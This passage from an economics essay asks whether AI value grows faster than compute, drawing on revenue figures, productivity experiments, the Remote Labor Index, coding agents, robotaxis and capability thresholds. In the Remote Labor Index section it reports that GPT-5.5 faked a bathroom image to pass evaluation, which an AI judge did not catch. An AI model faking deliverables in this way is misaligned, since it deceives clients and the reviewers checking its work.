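If prices fall ninefold a year, even Ord's figures imply only a short delay. A cost of $350 an hour would fall below the engineer's $120 in about six months and to about $4 in two years. The dispute over Ord's method also matters less at this rate, because one year of falling prices would offset a ninefold overstatement of costs, and just under two years would offset a 64-fold one.

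Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes a related objection. Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so his comparison doesn't show how much cheaper the same capability later becomes. Better training lets smaller models match earlier, larger ones. Developers can also use distillation, in which a large model generates reasoning for a smaller one to learn from.

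*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum analysis, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Its estimates range from about 16-fold to 60-fold a year, far above the roughly threefold estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier. The analysis leaves out many closed models because their training compute isn't known. If an omitted model reached some level earlier and with less compute than the first model in the data to reach it, the true decline at that level was slower than estimated.

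A price can also fall because a seller accepts a smaller margin. Prices for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are better evidence of falling costs because many companies can compete to run the same model.

Falling prices add little value on tasks AI already does cheaply. When AI costs 3% as much as a person, a further tenfold fall in price raises the saving from 97% to 99.7% of the human cost. The gain is much larger where AI costs nearly as much as a person, or where the work was never worth paying a person to do.

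### Convergence between models

Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually make cheaply trained models almost as capable as the best ones. They use a scaling law in which

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

The first term is a minimum that no amount of compute can reduce. Better chips and algorithms help every developer, so each dollar buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. A leading developer also increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year, while a small one always spends $1,000. The table shows the second term, the part of the loss that compute can remove, as a percentage of its starting value.

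| Years | Leader's training budget | Small developer's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 35% | 13% | 22 |
| 10 | $340 million | 12% | 1.7% | 10 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 4.2% | 0.2% | 4 |

The gap peaks after just over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing exponentially. With an older scaling law, whose exponent of 0.057 is close to Ord's, the gap peaks after about ten years.

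This convergence depends on how one measures capability. The difference between the two losses shrinks, but their ratio keeps growing. The small developer's removable loss is seven times the leader's after ten years and about 19 times after 15. If the error rate per step were proportional to that loss, the leader's agents could finish tasks seven times as long after ten years and about 19 times as long after 15. If capability is measured as the negative logarithm of the error, the leader's advantage grows by the same amount every year. Cheap models would therefore catch up in work where small differences in accuracy hardly matter, but not necessarily in long tasks without supervision.

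Gundlach and colleagues find some of this effect themselves. When a task requires several correct benchmark answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer. They also doubt that their argument applies fully to reinforcement learning and to training on model-generated data, because both can teach skills that aren't in human text. In competitive settings, a slightly better system may win nearly every time.

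The evidence from actual models is mixed. The gap in benchmark scores between the best models and the best of those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed markedly. In a comparison by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. Customers may therefore get close to the best performance at a low price even if small developers can't train such models.

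Better methods also let a rival match a leader with less compute than the leader used. At the rates in the forum analysis of catch-up progress, a rival three months behind would need between a third and half of the leader's original compute. However, benchmarks may not show differences in reliability. The models that Kelly and colleagues tested had similar best-case scores but very different consistency.

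### Who keeps the value

The value of an AI system to society is what its work is worth minus the cost of producing it. A developer's revenue depends on how much of that value it can charge customers for. Suppose a model does a job that would otherwise cost $100, and running it costs $3. If only one developer sells such a model, it can charge almost $100. Once several developers compete, the price may fall towards $3. The model creates $97 of value in both cases, but customers keep nearly all of it when the price is close to $3.

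If a rival sells slightly older capability at close to cost, customers will pay a leading developer extra only for the improvement since then. Suppose the value of the best model grows g-fold a year and the rival trails by t years. Leaving running costs aside, the leader can collect at most this share of the value:

1 − g^(−t)

With a lag of three months, the leader keeps 16% of the value if value doubles each year and 44% if it grows tenfold. With a lag of one month, these shares fall to about 6% and 17%. The leader therefore keeps more when value grows faster, and a shorter lag leaves more for customers.

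This can change which investments a developer should make. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that value doubles with each tenfold increase in compute and already stands at fifty times cost. Two more tenfold increases would be worthwhile for society. But if compute grows tenfold each year and the leader collects 16% of the value, its revenue is eight times its cost. The next tenfold increase would then cost more than the revenue it added, so the developer should not make it.

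Real customers may not switch to a cheaper rival so readily, because changing suppliers takes work and some will pay more for reliability or for software built around a particular model. A developer may also gain revenue without adding much value. If two equally good models share a market and one becomes slightly better at the same price, its developer could win most of the other's customers and nearly double its revenue, although customers as a group would be only slightly better off.

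## What revenue, experiments and deployment show

AI companies cite their own revenue as evidence that value keeps pace with compute. Experiments test this more directly by giving workers models of different sizes and measuring what they produce. But in those experiments a person does the task with AI's help, so they can't measure gains that appear only when AI works alone. Evidence of those gains has to come from freelance projects, coding agents and driverless taxis.

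### OpenAI's compute and revenue

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Year | Compute, in gigawatts | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
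| 2025 | about 1.9 | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Over two years, compute rose 9.5-fold and revenue rose tenfold, which gives an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute of 1.02. In the joined curves, returns to compute stop diminishing at an elasticity of 1, so these figures seem to strongly support heavy investment.

However, OpenAI would have reported the same numbers if its models had never improved but it had found ten times as many customers. If a million subscribers pay $20 a month each and one data centre can serve them all, ten million subscribers bring in ten times the revenue and need ten data centres, whatever the relation between capability and value. Friar's total covers all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers, so much of the growth may have come from adding customers.

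It is also unclear whether compute drove revenue or the reverse. Friar believes that more compute would have brought faster growth in customers and revenue. But according to the same post, OpenAI commits capital in stages as it sees demand, so higher sales also lead to more compute. Another problem is that gigawatts measure electrical power rather than calculation. If OpenAI's chips did twice as many calculations per watt in 2025 as in 2023, its compute grew 19-fold and the elasticity falls to 0.78.

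Revenue also depends on what a company sells and at what price. OpenAI began with consumer subscriptions, then added workplace subscriptions, usage-based pricing, shopping and advertising. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the company cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026. Customers would have to use the model five times as much for revenue from it to stay the same. To isolate the effect of capability, an analyst would have to hold the price, the product and the number of customers fixed.

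In that July post, Friar suggests a better measure: the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, oversight and errors. This is close to the worker cost in Demirer and colleagues' model of AI chains. The post gives no figures for this cost, but if OpenAI published them for successive models on the same work, outsiders could see whether it falls abruptly.

### Anthropic's growth and costs

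Anthropic has grown even faster. Its revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the securities filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

If capability rises steadily over time, as it roughly does on the Epoch index, value that is exponential in capability grows at a constant rate, and super-exponential value grows at a rising rate. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rose from an average of 84% over the previous two quarters to 144% in the second quarter, then fell to 47% in the third. The 84% average relies on first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, which is inferred from the second quarter's growth. Revenue also rose by less in dollars in the third quarter, by $5.4 billion compared with almost $7 billion in the second.

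One slower quarter doesn't refute super-exponential value, because lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off the third quarter's growth. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%. The earlier acceleration didn't establish super-exponential value either, because Anthropic may have been winning customers from its rivals.

The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed this mainly on computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals, and also cited a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. By this measure, operating profit rose from about $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.55 billion in the third, so $5.4 billion of extra revenue added only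 about $350 million of profit.

These thin returns are due more to the price of scarce computing capacity than to any levelling off in what models can do. Anthropic expects its own data centres to lower that price. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing, so they are evidence that the company expects growth, not that value is convex in capability.

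### The translation experiment

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) removed most of these complications by varying only the model. The experiment randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Each translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, taking about ten minutes per text. Three experienced translators graded the results from 1 to 7, and an average grade of 6 or more earned a $2 bonus.

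Translators worked 12.3% faster and scored a quarter of a point higher on quality when their model was trained with ten times the compute. Their earnings per minute, which combine speed and quality, rose by 16.1%. The elasticity of earnings per minute with respect to training compute is therefore log₁₀ 1.161, or about 0.065. At that rate, doubling a translator's earnings per minute would take about 44,000 times the compute.

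A larger model can be worth its cost even when the elasticity is low, if enough people use it. Suppose raising training spending from $1 billion to $10 billion makes a model's users 16.1% more productive. The extra $9 billion pays off if those users would otherwise have produced at least $56 billion of work during the model's life. For the next step, to $100 billion, the figure is about $480 billion.

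The translation estimate is imprecise. Merali reports a p-value of 0.001 for earnings, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large one time in a thousand, but the standard error in the paper's table implies about one in a hundred. The models spanned only slightly more than two tenfold increases in compute. Merali fitted a straight line, which assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same amount (an estimated 19 cents a minute), so the result can't show whether later increases add more than earlier ones.

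Slower translators got most of the gain in speed. Ten times the compute cut their time by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for those who had been faster on a first text without AI. One would expect this if a better model mainly makes up for skills a person lacks, since the benefit would then shrink as the person's skill increases.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a similar experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant could again use either one of 13 models or none. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7. Merali called a task agentic if it required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The other tasks involved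 analysis and writing.

Access to any model raised quality by 0.6 points and earnings per minute by 81% without bonuses and 146% with them. These percentages use a baseline from the regression, not the control group's average. In the raw averages, earnings rose by 50% without bonuses and 71% with them.

The average time per task fell by only 6%, which could easily be chance. Average earnings per minute can rise much more because a few very fast workers pull them up. If two people each take 20 minutes to earn $15, both make 75 cents a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 35, the average time is still 20 minutes, but they make $3.00 and 43 cents a minute, an average of $1.71.

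The next table gives the results on better models, which matter more for convexity.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One year of model progress, all tasks | 8% less time | p of about 0.04 |
| One year of model progress, analysis and writing | 10.7% less time | p below 0.05 |
| One year of model progress, agentic tasks | 4.8% less time | not distinguishable from zero |
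| Ten times the training compute, all tasks | 6% less time | p of about 0.31 |
| Ten times the training compute, grade of assisted work | no change | p of about 0.85 |
| Ten times the training compute, grade of AI working alone | 0.51 points higher | p below 0.01 |

The compute estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more. The point estimate implies an elasticity of speed with respect to training compute of about 0.026, less than half the figure for earnings in translation.

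Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the split compares estimates from two different samples. The compute estimate includes only people who had AI. The estimate for a year of progress also includes the control group, treating its members as if they had used a model released in November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having better AI.

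Access to AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks and by 34 cents a minute on agentic tasks, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). But participants had only a text chatbot that couldn't operate other software, so this result is little evidence about today's agents. The evidence that agentic work also benefits less from newer models is weak. Once Merali controls for participants' backgrounds, the yearly reductions in time are practically the same, at 9.6% for agentic tasks and 10.5% for the others.

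From these results, Merali forecasts that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The forecast starts from the 81% gain and assumes that task times fall by 8% a year. Starting from the raw 50% instead lowers it to about 14.5%. The resulting productivity growth is convex over time, as Merali says, but training compute was growing about sixfold a year. Even if compute accounted for all the progress, the elasticity of task speed with respect to compute would be only about 0.05.

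### What assisted work leaves out

The most interesting result is the difference between the last two rows of the table. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.5 on average. Models working alone scored higher the more compute had gone into them, and the best averaged more than 6. Yet people who used AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, improving the work of weak models and making the work of the strongest worse.

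Copying the best model's answer would usually have earned a participant the bonus. Participants may not have known how good the answers were, or may have stopped once the work seemed acceptable. A study that measured only assisted work would have found no gain in quality from more compute, even though the models themselves were improving quickly.

Measurements of speed have a similar limitation. As in an AI chain, a task takes at least as long as the person spends giving instructions and checking the work, however good the model is. Removing the person would save that time, but an experiment in which a person has to take part in every task can't measure the saving. The low elasticities of 0.065 and 0.026 therefore apply only to AI used as an assistant, and don't rule out a jump when AI takes over the whole task.

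Merali's payment scheme is a small example of such a jump. On the line fitted to the models' own grades, the average answer reaches the bonus grade of 5 at about 10²⁶ operations of training compute. If every answer scored the average, pay would double at that point and stay flat just before and after it. Real grades vary, so total pay would rise more gradually. But the example depends only on a steady rise in quality and a customer who pays extra above a certain standard.

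### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do whole jobs that people have paid for. It uses 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, sound editing and data analysis. Most were past work bought from professionals on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

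An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index gives no partial credit and leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Raters found that 46% of the submissions from all agents were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. When Mazeika and colleagues had raters compare agents with one another, newer models generally did better than older ones. Capability was therefore already rising when hardly any of the work was good enough to sell.

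The success rate has since risen quickly. The middle rows below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026, and the last two come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | −3.1 |
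| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | −0.4 |

The log-odds of success rose by 3.3 in 13 months, nearly twice the yearly pace on METR's software tasks and more than eight times the pace in the survey of worker ratings. Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise each draft. It also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $50 for the other new models, because Fable's tokens cost more.

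The largest step was between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as an upgrade. The newer model gained less than five percentage points on a test of office work scored against a list of requirements, but 23 points on the Remote Labor Index. Scores also rose from 45% to 73% on chart reading and from 28% to 65% on simulated robot control.

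Better vision may explain why so many projects came within reach together. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the 2025 failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where checking requires looking at the result. Many projects may therefore have required a similar level of that one ability. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and testing it would require knowing which projects Fable 5.2 newly completed.

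The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer, so compounding errors do not seem to be the main obstacle. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

A higher success rate could turn a loss into a saving. Suppose a client tries an agent first, at $150 per attempt, and pays a professional the average $633 only if the result is unacceptable. With a 15.8% success rate, the agent saves an average of $100 in professional fees per attempt, so the client loses $50. With a 41.3% success rate, it saves $261, so the client gains $111. The client breaks even at about 24%. But if agents succeed mainly on cheap projects, the client may still lose. Manus's successes were worth about half the average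 project, and if the same were true of Fable 5.2, even its 41.3% success rate would leave the client about $20 worse off per attempt.

The client also has to recognise a bad result. Human raters took about 11 minutes per submission, so their time costs little compared with the project. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on earlier models, but it still passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it passed was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

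In the index, each project has a threshold at which the work becomes acceptable and is suddenly worth its full price. The total across projects has been accelerating, but the index doesn't yet show how that curve ends. If the thresholds are independent, gains are largest around the middle and shrink afterwards, and 41% is close to the middle.

Results from an actual workplace are less dramatic. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report on tests of models on Epoch AI staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A system at that level can save an employee time but doesn't replace them. In a later round with six models, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

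A higher score on the index also does not mean that clients stop hiring. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. This fits the idea that the remaining human tasks become more valuable, but clients may simply choose to use AI on larger projects.

### Coding agents

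Businesses have adopted autonomous AI fastest in programming. Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release, and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. During these months, Willison saw models cross his "invisible capability line", and Anthropic's total revenue then grew fastest in the second quarter of 2026.

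The timing is consistent with a threshold, but a popular new product's revenue can also climb this fast from a low base without one, as early customers tell others and companies approve the software. To separate the two explanations, a company could compare how much the same customers used the agent just before and after a new model arrived at the same price. A jump within days would suggest that capability was the cause, since word of mouth and company approvals take longer.

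AI companies themselves use coding agents heavily. By July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 99.8% of the tokens that AI generated for the company's staff each week. That figure exaggerates how much work has shifted from chatbots to agents, because agents write far more text. If one agent task used 500 times as many tokens as one chat reply, equal numbers of each would give the same 99.8%.

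Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). When a person and an agent worked together, however, the agent spent 80% of the session waiting for the person to reply. Without the waiting, the same model could do up to five times as much in the same time.

That is a rough upper limit on what removing supervision could add to an agent's output, and it supports the view that human attention is the scarce resource. It doesn't measure value, because six hours of an agent's work may be worth more or less than one hour of a person's, and agents may spend much of that time on jobs nobody would have paid a person to do.

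Dominguez also reports that the share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% over roughly the same period. This is what one would expect if agents had become able to do most of a junior engineer's tasks. But a company growing this fast may want experienced people for other reasons, and Anthropic is not a typical employer. Overall, coding agents are good evidence of very rapid growth but only suggestive evidence of a threshold.

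### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are a clearer case because it is easy to see the threshold at which a car no longer needs a person behind the wheel. Suppose a taxi earns $30 an hour in fares, the car costs $15 an hour to run and a driver costs $25 an hour. The company loses $10 an hour with a driver on board for emergencies, however rarely they happen, and makes $15 an hour without one. Years of steady improvement in safety therefore earn the company almost nothing until the car is safe enough to run without the driver.

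Waymo's history follows this pattern. Google began the project in 2009 and spent heavily on it for more than a decade while earning very little. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Fortune reported that by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

But most of Waymo's growth came long after its first cars drove without a driver. It reached 100,000 paid rides a week only in August 2024, nearly four years after opening to the public in Phoenix, and rides have doubled about once a year since then. The company has had to build cars, map cities and get permission to operate in each new place. A car that can manage without a driver on wide, dry streets may still need one in snow or heavy traffic, so Waymo has also had to make driverless operation work in new conditions. The value of a single car jumps when it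 no longer needs a driver, but the company's total value has grown steadily as it removed drivers from more cars in more cities.

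## Whether thresholds exist and can be identified in advance

Waymo knew from the start that the threshold that mattered was whether a taxi could run without a driver. Most work has no such obvious threshold, and sceptics raise three objections to the idea. Some argue that organisations adopt technology too slowly for any level of capability to have sudden effects. Others argue that the jumps researchers see come from how they score their tests. A third group accepts that thresholds exist but doubts that anyone can locate one before AI has passed it, which would make thresholds useless for deciding how much to invest.

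### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

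Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to thresholds a few weeks later in their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as people at most mental work. The essay argues that no capability threshold will have sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. Its first reason, in the version Machine Learning Times (2025) reprinted, is that industries need many complementary innovations before they can use a general-purpose system productively. A hospital, for example, might need new record systems, retrained staff and rules about who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

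Neither has changed position much since. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, said that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He allowed that the framework could fail after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than capability does. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people's use of generative AI has so far been ordinary enough to be boring.

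Slow adoption would weaken the case for investment even if thresholds are real. Suppose a new model makes $100 billion of work a year worth handing over to AI on release, and rivals match it three years later. If every customer switches at once, the developer can compete for $300 billion of work before it loses its lead. If customers switch at an even pace over ten years, it can compete for only $45 billion.

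However, organisations may be slow to reorganise around AI because it is not yet reliable enough. Suppose reorganising a department would cost a firm $500,000. While people have to check everything the AI does, the change saves $50,000 a year and takes ten years to pay for itself. If the AI becomes reliable enough to work unchecked and the saving rises to $400,000 a year, the change pays for itself in 15 months. Someone who saw only the years before that improvement might blame the firm's habits for a delay that made financial sense.

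Businesses adopted coding agents within months once the agents worked well, which supports this reply. But programmers can check code with automatic tests and change tools without reorganising a company, and Waymo's gradual expansion shows that reliability removes only one obstacle. The lack of a sudden effect on the whole economy in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because most jobs may not have reached their thresholds yet. In Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, no model met the standard for an employee.

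In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan also argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. A firm would then have to adopt AI before the AI was reliable enough to justify it. Cotra asks what would happen if systems got better at transferring skills from areas where training data is easy to collect. The recent jump in the Remote Labor Index is some evidence for her side, because its projects come from many kinds of client. But each project comes with complete instructions and files, and the hard part of many jobs is working out what those should contain.

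The two explanations are difficult to separate by comparing industries, because both predict slow adoption in medicine, law and finance. If organisations are the obstacle, adoption should be slowest where many departments and regulators have to agree. If unreliability is the obstacle, adoption should be slowest where mistakes are serious and hard to detect.

### Jumps that come from the measure

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of emergent abilities in a 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on simple arithmetic problems stayed close to zero across several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

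In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many such jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

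Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right rises steadily from 50% to 100%, and errors in different digits are independent.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 3.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 100% |

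Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right, and its errors are independent. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, each step adds half a correct digit on average, but the steps add 5, 9, 16, 26 and 41 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer. A small test can make the improvement look even more sudden, because a model with 50% accuracy per digit has about an even chance of scoring zero on 20 questions and so may appear to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters it got wrong, or used larger tests, they saw steady improvement instead of a jump.

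Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 plus 23 has no use for 37, even though it's close. The same is true of much paid work. For example, a bank can't process a payment to an account number with one wrong digit. If customers pay nothing for a partly finished job, their payments follow the last column of the table, so the value of the work does jump when the score jumps.

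Whether a jump in a score matters economically depends on whether customers pay by the rule used for scoring. Many don't. For example, a client may pay most of the price for a translation with one clumsy paragraph. On that kind of work, where success also hardly falls as tasks get longer, economic value may not jump at all.

If the scoring argument is right, thresholds are also easier to predict. When a smooth measure underlies a jump, a forecaster can extrapolate it and work out when whole answers will start to be right. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, when it predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

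Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors when a job has many parts. If a job has 50 parts and a forecaster expects each to succeed 98% of the time, the whole job should succeed 36% of the time. But if the true rate per part is 97% or 99%, the whole job succeeds 22% or 61% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the success rate per part can move the predicted date of the threshold by a model generation or more.

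Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on several tests stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and only then began to improve. This held even with scores that give partial credit. Extrapolating such a score from models whose loss was still above that value would have predicted no progress.

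### METR's one-month marker

METR's researchers named a threshold in advance. When Kwa and colleagues introduced time horizons in 2025, they extrapolated the trend to a one-month horizon (counted as 167 working hours) and expected AI to reach it within about five years.

They gave two reasons for choosing a month. One came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had proposed rating AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. Ngo argued that an AI that outperforms most experts who are given a month could write large software applications, found a company or make new scientific discoveries. The other reason was that new employees become productive after about a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does, instead of being limited to tasks that need little background knowledge.

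Ngo's standard is much higher than METR's measure. Ngo meant a system that beats most experts at most kinds of mental work, whereas a one-month time horizon means an even chance of success on software tasks that take people a month. The comparison with a new employee is closer to how firms work, but it assumes that the AI keeps what it learns. An AI without lasting memory might have to repeat the employee's first month of learning for every project.

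Neither reason implies that value would rise especially fast at a horizon of one month. A system with a three-week horizon could also write large applications, and one with a five-week horizon would not obviously be worth much more. A month is a round number in a range where AI would probably be very valuable, so it is a useful marker for following progress, but it is not evidence of convexity.

A system could also pass METR's marker, which uses 50% reliability, and still be unsuitable for unsupervised work. An AI with a one-month horizon at that level could work for only about 2.4 hours at 99% reliability if its hazard rate is constant, and for less than nine minutes if the rate declines as Hamilton found.

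Progress towards the one-month marker has been faster than expected. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026, which is 3.3 doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will reach a month around June 2027. At the original rate of doubling every seven months, it would take until March 2028.

### Earlier thresholds and what followed

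Other named thresholds suggest that investors can rarely infer much about value from AI reaching one. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, and for decades many people treated passing it as the point at which machines could think. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in which a judge held two short text conversations and had to say which partner was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

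In a second example, CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT research centre, extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling time to predict that in early 2027 a model could do a full day's intellectual work with a 50% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a measured horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, about a year earlier than predicted.

| Named threshold | When AI reached it | What followed |
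|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi rides open to the public | October 2020 | Nearly four years to reach 100,000 paid rides a week, then about one doubling a year |
| Passing a short Turing test | Early 2025 | OpenAI's revenue grew 3.3-fold that year, compared with threefold the year before |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Solutions to famous open problems about a year later |
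| A day of software work at 50% success | February 2026 | Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the next quarter and 47% in the one after |

Only the taxi threshold removed a person from paid work, and the investment case depends on that kind of change. The other companies' revenue could have been much the same if nobody had named a threshold. The Olympiad score preceded an important development, but nobody could have used the value of gold medals to predict what would happen next or when.

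In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known forecast that turned out to be wrong. He said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. Hinton specified a task and a date, but he did not say how reliable AI would have to be before hospitals replaced radiologists, or mention the other work radiologists do.

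Altman's "Three Observations" also gives no success rate for its threshold, so nobody can say whether AI has crossed it. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, is about two working days. By one reading, it had therefore matched Altman's imagined software engineer by April 2026, but its horizon at 80% success was less than half a day.

### Mathematics as a test case

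Mathematics in 2026 provides the clearest recent example of a sudden change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Damon Binder (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. They included the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which was resolved on 20 November. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), a blog post on Binder's analysis, adds that AI was involved in 88 of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, and that the six months matched about 25 years of earlier progress.

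Hardly anyone predicted the timing from a measurement. Dynomight, a blogger who does mathematical research, wrote in October that people would later say the path had been obvious, and recorded how confusing it felt at the time. Dynomight's *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026) describes language models as still "toys" in 2024 and astonishing by early 2026.

Published comments show the same pattern. In an interview from before the summer of 2026, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. According to the interview's title, AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. On 3 August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest successes as solutions to problems posed by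 Paul Erdős, many of which few people had worked on. Five weeks later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem.

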